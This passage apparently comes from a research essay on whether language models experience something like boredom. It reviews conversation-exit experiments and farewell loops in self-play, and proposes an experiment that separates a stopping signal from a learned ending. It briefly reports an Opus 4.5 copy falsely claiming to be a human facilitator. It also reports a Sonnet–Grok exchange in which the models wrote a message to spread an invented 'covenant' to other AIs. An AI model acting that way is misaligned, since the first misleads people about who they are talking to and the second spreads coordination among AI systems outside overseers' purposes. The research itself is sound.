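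### Other experiments with an exit

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) compared three ways for a model to leave a conversation: a tool it can call, a phrase it can write, and a temporary message asking whether it wants to leave. Three open models continued real conversations between people and chatbots, and left 0.28 to 32 percent of them, depending on the model and the method. The researchers estimated a true rate of 0.06 to 7 percent after correcting for mistaken exits and for models leaving more readily when another model had written the earlier replies.

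These low rates suggest that most models don't leave a conversation just because they can. That makes Opus 4's early departures more notable, although the models and conversations were different. People usually bring a chatbot a task and leave when it is done, so the model seldom has to keep replying after the conversation has run out of things to address.

Ensign and colleagues examined 8,319 conversations that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose to end, along with the reasons it gave. Their list of categories includes abusive users, disgusting topics and the model's own mistakes, but not boredom. The closest category is users who keep repeating a request, often after a refusal. This is only weak evidence that models don't get bored, because the researchers don't claim that their list is complete, and the test conversations they built from it have only one user message each, too few for anything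 to become stale.

In one of the categories, models left when a user insisted on being the assistant. A model in self-play may believe it is in that situation unless the experimenter explains the set-up, so an early exit could result from confusion about roles. This is unlikely to explain Opus 4's exits if those runs opened like Anthropic's published transcripts, in which the copies greet each other as AI models.

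Zhang also gave his models exit tools, but wrote descriptions that discouraged their use. One description prohibited calling the tool, and the others claimed that leaving would kill puppies, cost $10,000 or make an intern run across an office. In some runs, the system prompt also required the models to end the conversation. Sonnet 4 called the prohibited tool once, and no model called the other three. The models could have avoided those three because of the stated consequences, so the lack of calls doesn't show a preference for staying. Zhang also thought that the models were more guarded and the conversations reached their loops faster when tools were available, so the tools may have affected the conversations even when no model used them.

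Everyday use of Claude won't settle the question either. Anthropic treats the ability to leave as a way to protect models from potentially distressing interactions. According to Ensign and colleagues, Anthropic instructed Opus 4 to end a conversation only as a last resort, after many attempts at redirection. A model that follows those instructions would stay in a merely dull conversation whether or not it had a signal to leave.

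Ensign and colleagues also suggest making replies optional without ending the conversation, so that a model could respond again if the user changed the subject. In self-play, this would test whether forced replies cause farewell loops. If both speakers skipped their turns after one exchange of goodbyes, it would show that the loops depend on the script requiring a reply.

### A signal to stop or a familiar ending

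Opus 4's early exits could come from a signal that tracks how much the conversation still offers. After several turns on consciousness, the copies may have had less left to say and ended the conversation for that reason. Such a signal would let the model detect falling returns, as functional theories of boredom require, even though it had no chance to act on them in ordinary self-play.

The models may instead have learned what a finished conversation looks like. Their training text contains many conversations in which people discuss something, thank each other and stop. The models would then be likely to end a conversation after a round of thanks, even if there was more to say. Mythos Preview's tendency to wrap up conversations that seem to be going well fits this explanation better than it fits a signal that tracks falling returns.

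In one of the Opus 4.5 runs, a copy received a message ending with the word "complete". It wrote the label that opens a human's turn, added a note that the conversation was finished, and then claimed to have been a human facilitator all along. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* suggested that the word "complete" had led the model to continue the text as a document instead of answering as a speaker. If so, this is a clear case of a learned ending, but it happened in only one run. The other copy replied with a question, so the conversation would have continued if not for the turn limit.

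A model that has learned how to end conversations could still have a signal that prompts it to end them, just as people follow conventions when they say goodbye but may start because they are bored. The timing of the model's goodbyes could help show whether it has such a signal. If it starts sooner when little remains to be said, something in it responds to the state of the conversation. But convention is enough to explain its behaviour if it starts after any exchange of thanks, even halfway through a promising discussion.

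### Why stopping is not switching

A person who leaves a dull conversation usually goes on to do something else, but nothing follows for a model that ends one. Functional theories of boredom predict that a bored agent will look for a new pursuit, so the model's exit only partly fits them and may be closer to apathy, in Bench and Lench's terms.

The difference is clearest for theories based on opportunity costs. In the earlier foraging example, turn 7 on a subject yields 0.82 units of novelty and turn 8 would yield 0.58. An agent with no other subject to switch to would stop after turn 7 if each turn also required 0.7 units of effort, because turn 8 would then leave it 0.12 units worse off.

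But a new subject would be better still. In the example, a change of subject followed by four turns on the new one yields 17.7 units over nine turns. After subtracting 6.3 units of effort, the agent gains 11.4 units, compared with zero for stopping. An agent that left at turn 7 to save effort would miss a much better option. The numbers are invented, but any agent that values fresh subjects and can introduce them with little effort should try one before it leaves. If a signal did cause Opus 4's exits, it seems to have favoured ending the conversation over changing the subject.

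A conversation between Claude Sonnet and Grok in the Alignment Forum survey shows the same preference more explicitly. The two models had invented a colour, sworn a covenant to it and written a message to spread it to other AIs. Sonnet then warned that they were repeating their own outputs and might be losing the noise that produces novelty, which is close to a report of falling returns. But it suggested that they consider ending the exchange before the idea wore out, rather than discuss something new. Grok agreed, and the conversation shrank to a few symbols sent back and forth.

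Sonnet's warning may have been only another move in an elaborate game. Taken at face value, though, it suggests that a model could notice that an activity has gone stale and respond by trying to stop. If it couldn't leave the conversation, such a model would produce a farewell loop. The loop would show that the model lacks a push towards new activities, but not that it fails to notice when the current one is stale.

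### A test with three options

An experimenter could separate these possibilities by asking a model during a conversation whether it wants to continue, change the subject or end the conversation. The model would propose any new subject itself rather than pick from a menu of activities. A choice to end would have to take effect at once and carry no stated penalty. The experimenter would ask in a message and delete it afterwards so that it didn't become part of the conversation.

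The conversations leading up to the choice should vary in two ways. In half of them, the speakers would still be adding new ideas, and in the other half they would be repeating themselves. Separately, half would end with an exchange of thanks and goodbyes. Prepared histories of equal length would keep the number of turns from affecting the result. The predictions are:

| Explanation | New ideas, no goodbye | Repetition, no goodbye | New ideas, then goodbyes | Repetition, then goodbyes |
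|---|---|---|---|---|
| A switching signal | Continue | Change the subject | Continue | Change the subject |
| A signal only to stop | Continue | End | Continue | End |
| A learned ending | Continue | Continue | End | End |

A model could have both a signal and a learned ending, so the experimenter should compare the rates and not expect every run to match one row. Suppose there are 120 runs of each kind. Without goodbyes, the model ends 5 percent of the conversations that contain new ideas and 10 percent of the repetitive ones. With goodbyes, it ends 70 and 75 percent. Goodbyes therefore raise the rate by 65 percentage points. Repetition raises it by five on average, with a standard error of about three, so its effect could be due to chance.

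Ensign and colleagues found that models' answers could depend strongly on whether staying or leaving came first, so the order of the options should also vary. Three options have six possible orders, and each order could appear in 20 of the 120 runs. They also found that the wording of the offer changed how often models left, so the differences between kinds of conversation would be more reliable than the overall share of exits.

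After a model chooses to change the subject, the conversation should continue for at least ten turns, because a model that announces a new subject and then resumes its goodbyes has not switched. The partner should be a script that accepts any subject, since a live partner might lead the model back to repeating goodbyes.

A second set of runs would remove the option to end the conversation, as in ordinary self-play. The most informative models would be those that chose to end the repetitive conversations in the first set. If they now changed the subject, they would have a second choice for dealing with staleness, and their farewell loops in ordinary self-play would need another explanation, such as the partner's influence or not thinking of other subjects. If they chose to continue, the push to stop would not have turned into a push to do something else, even though they were shown that option.
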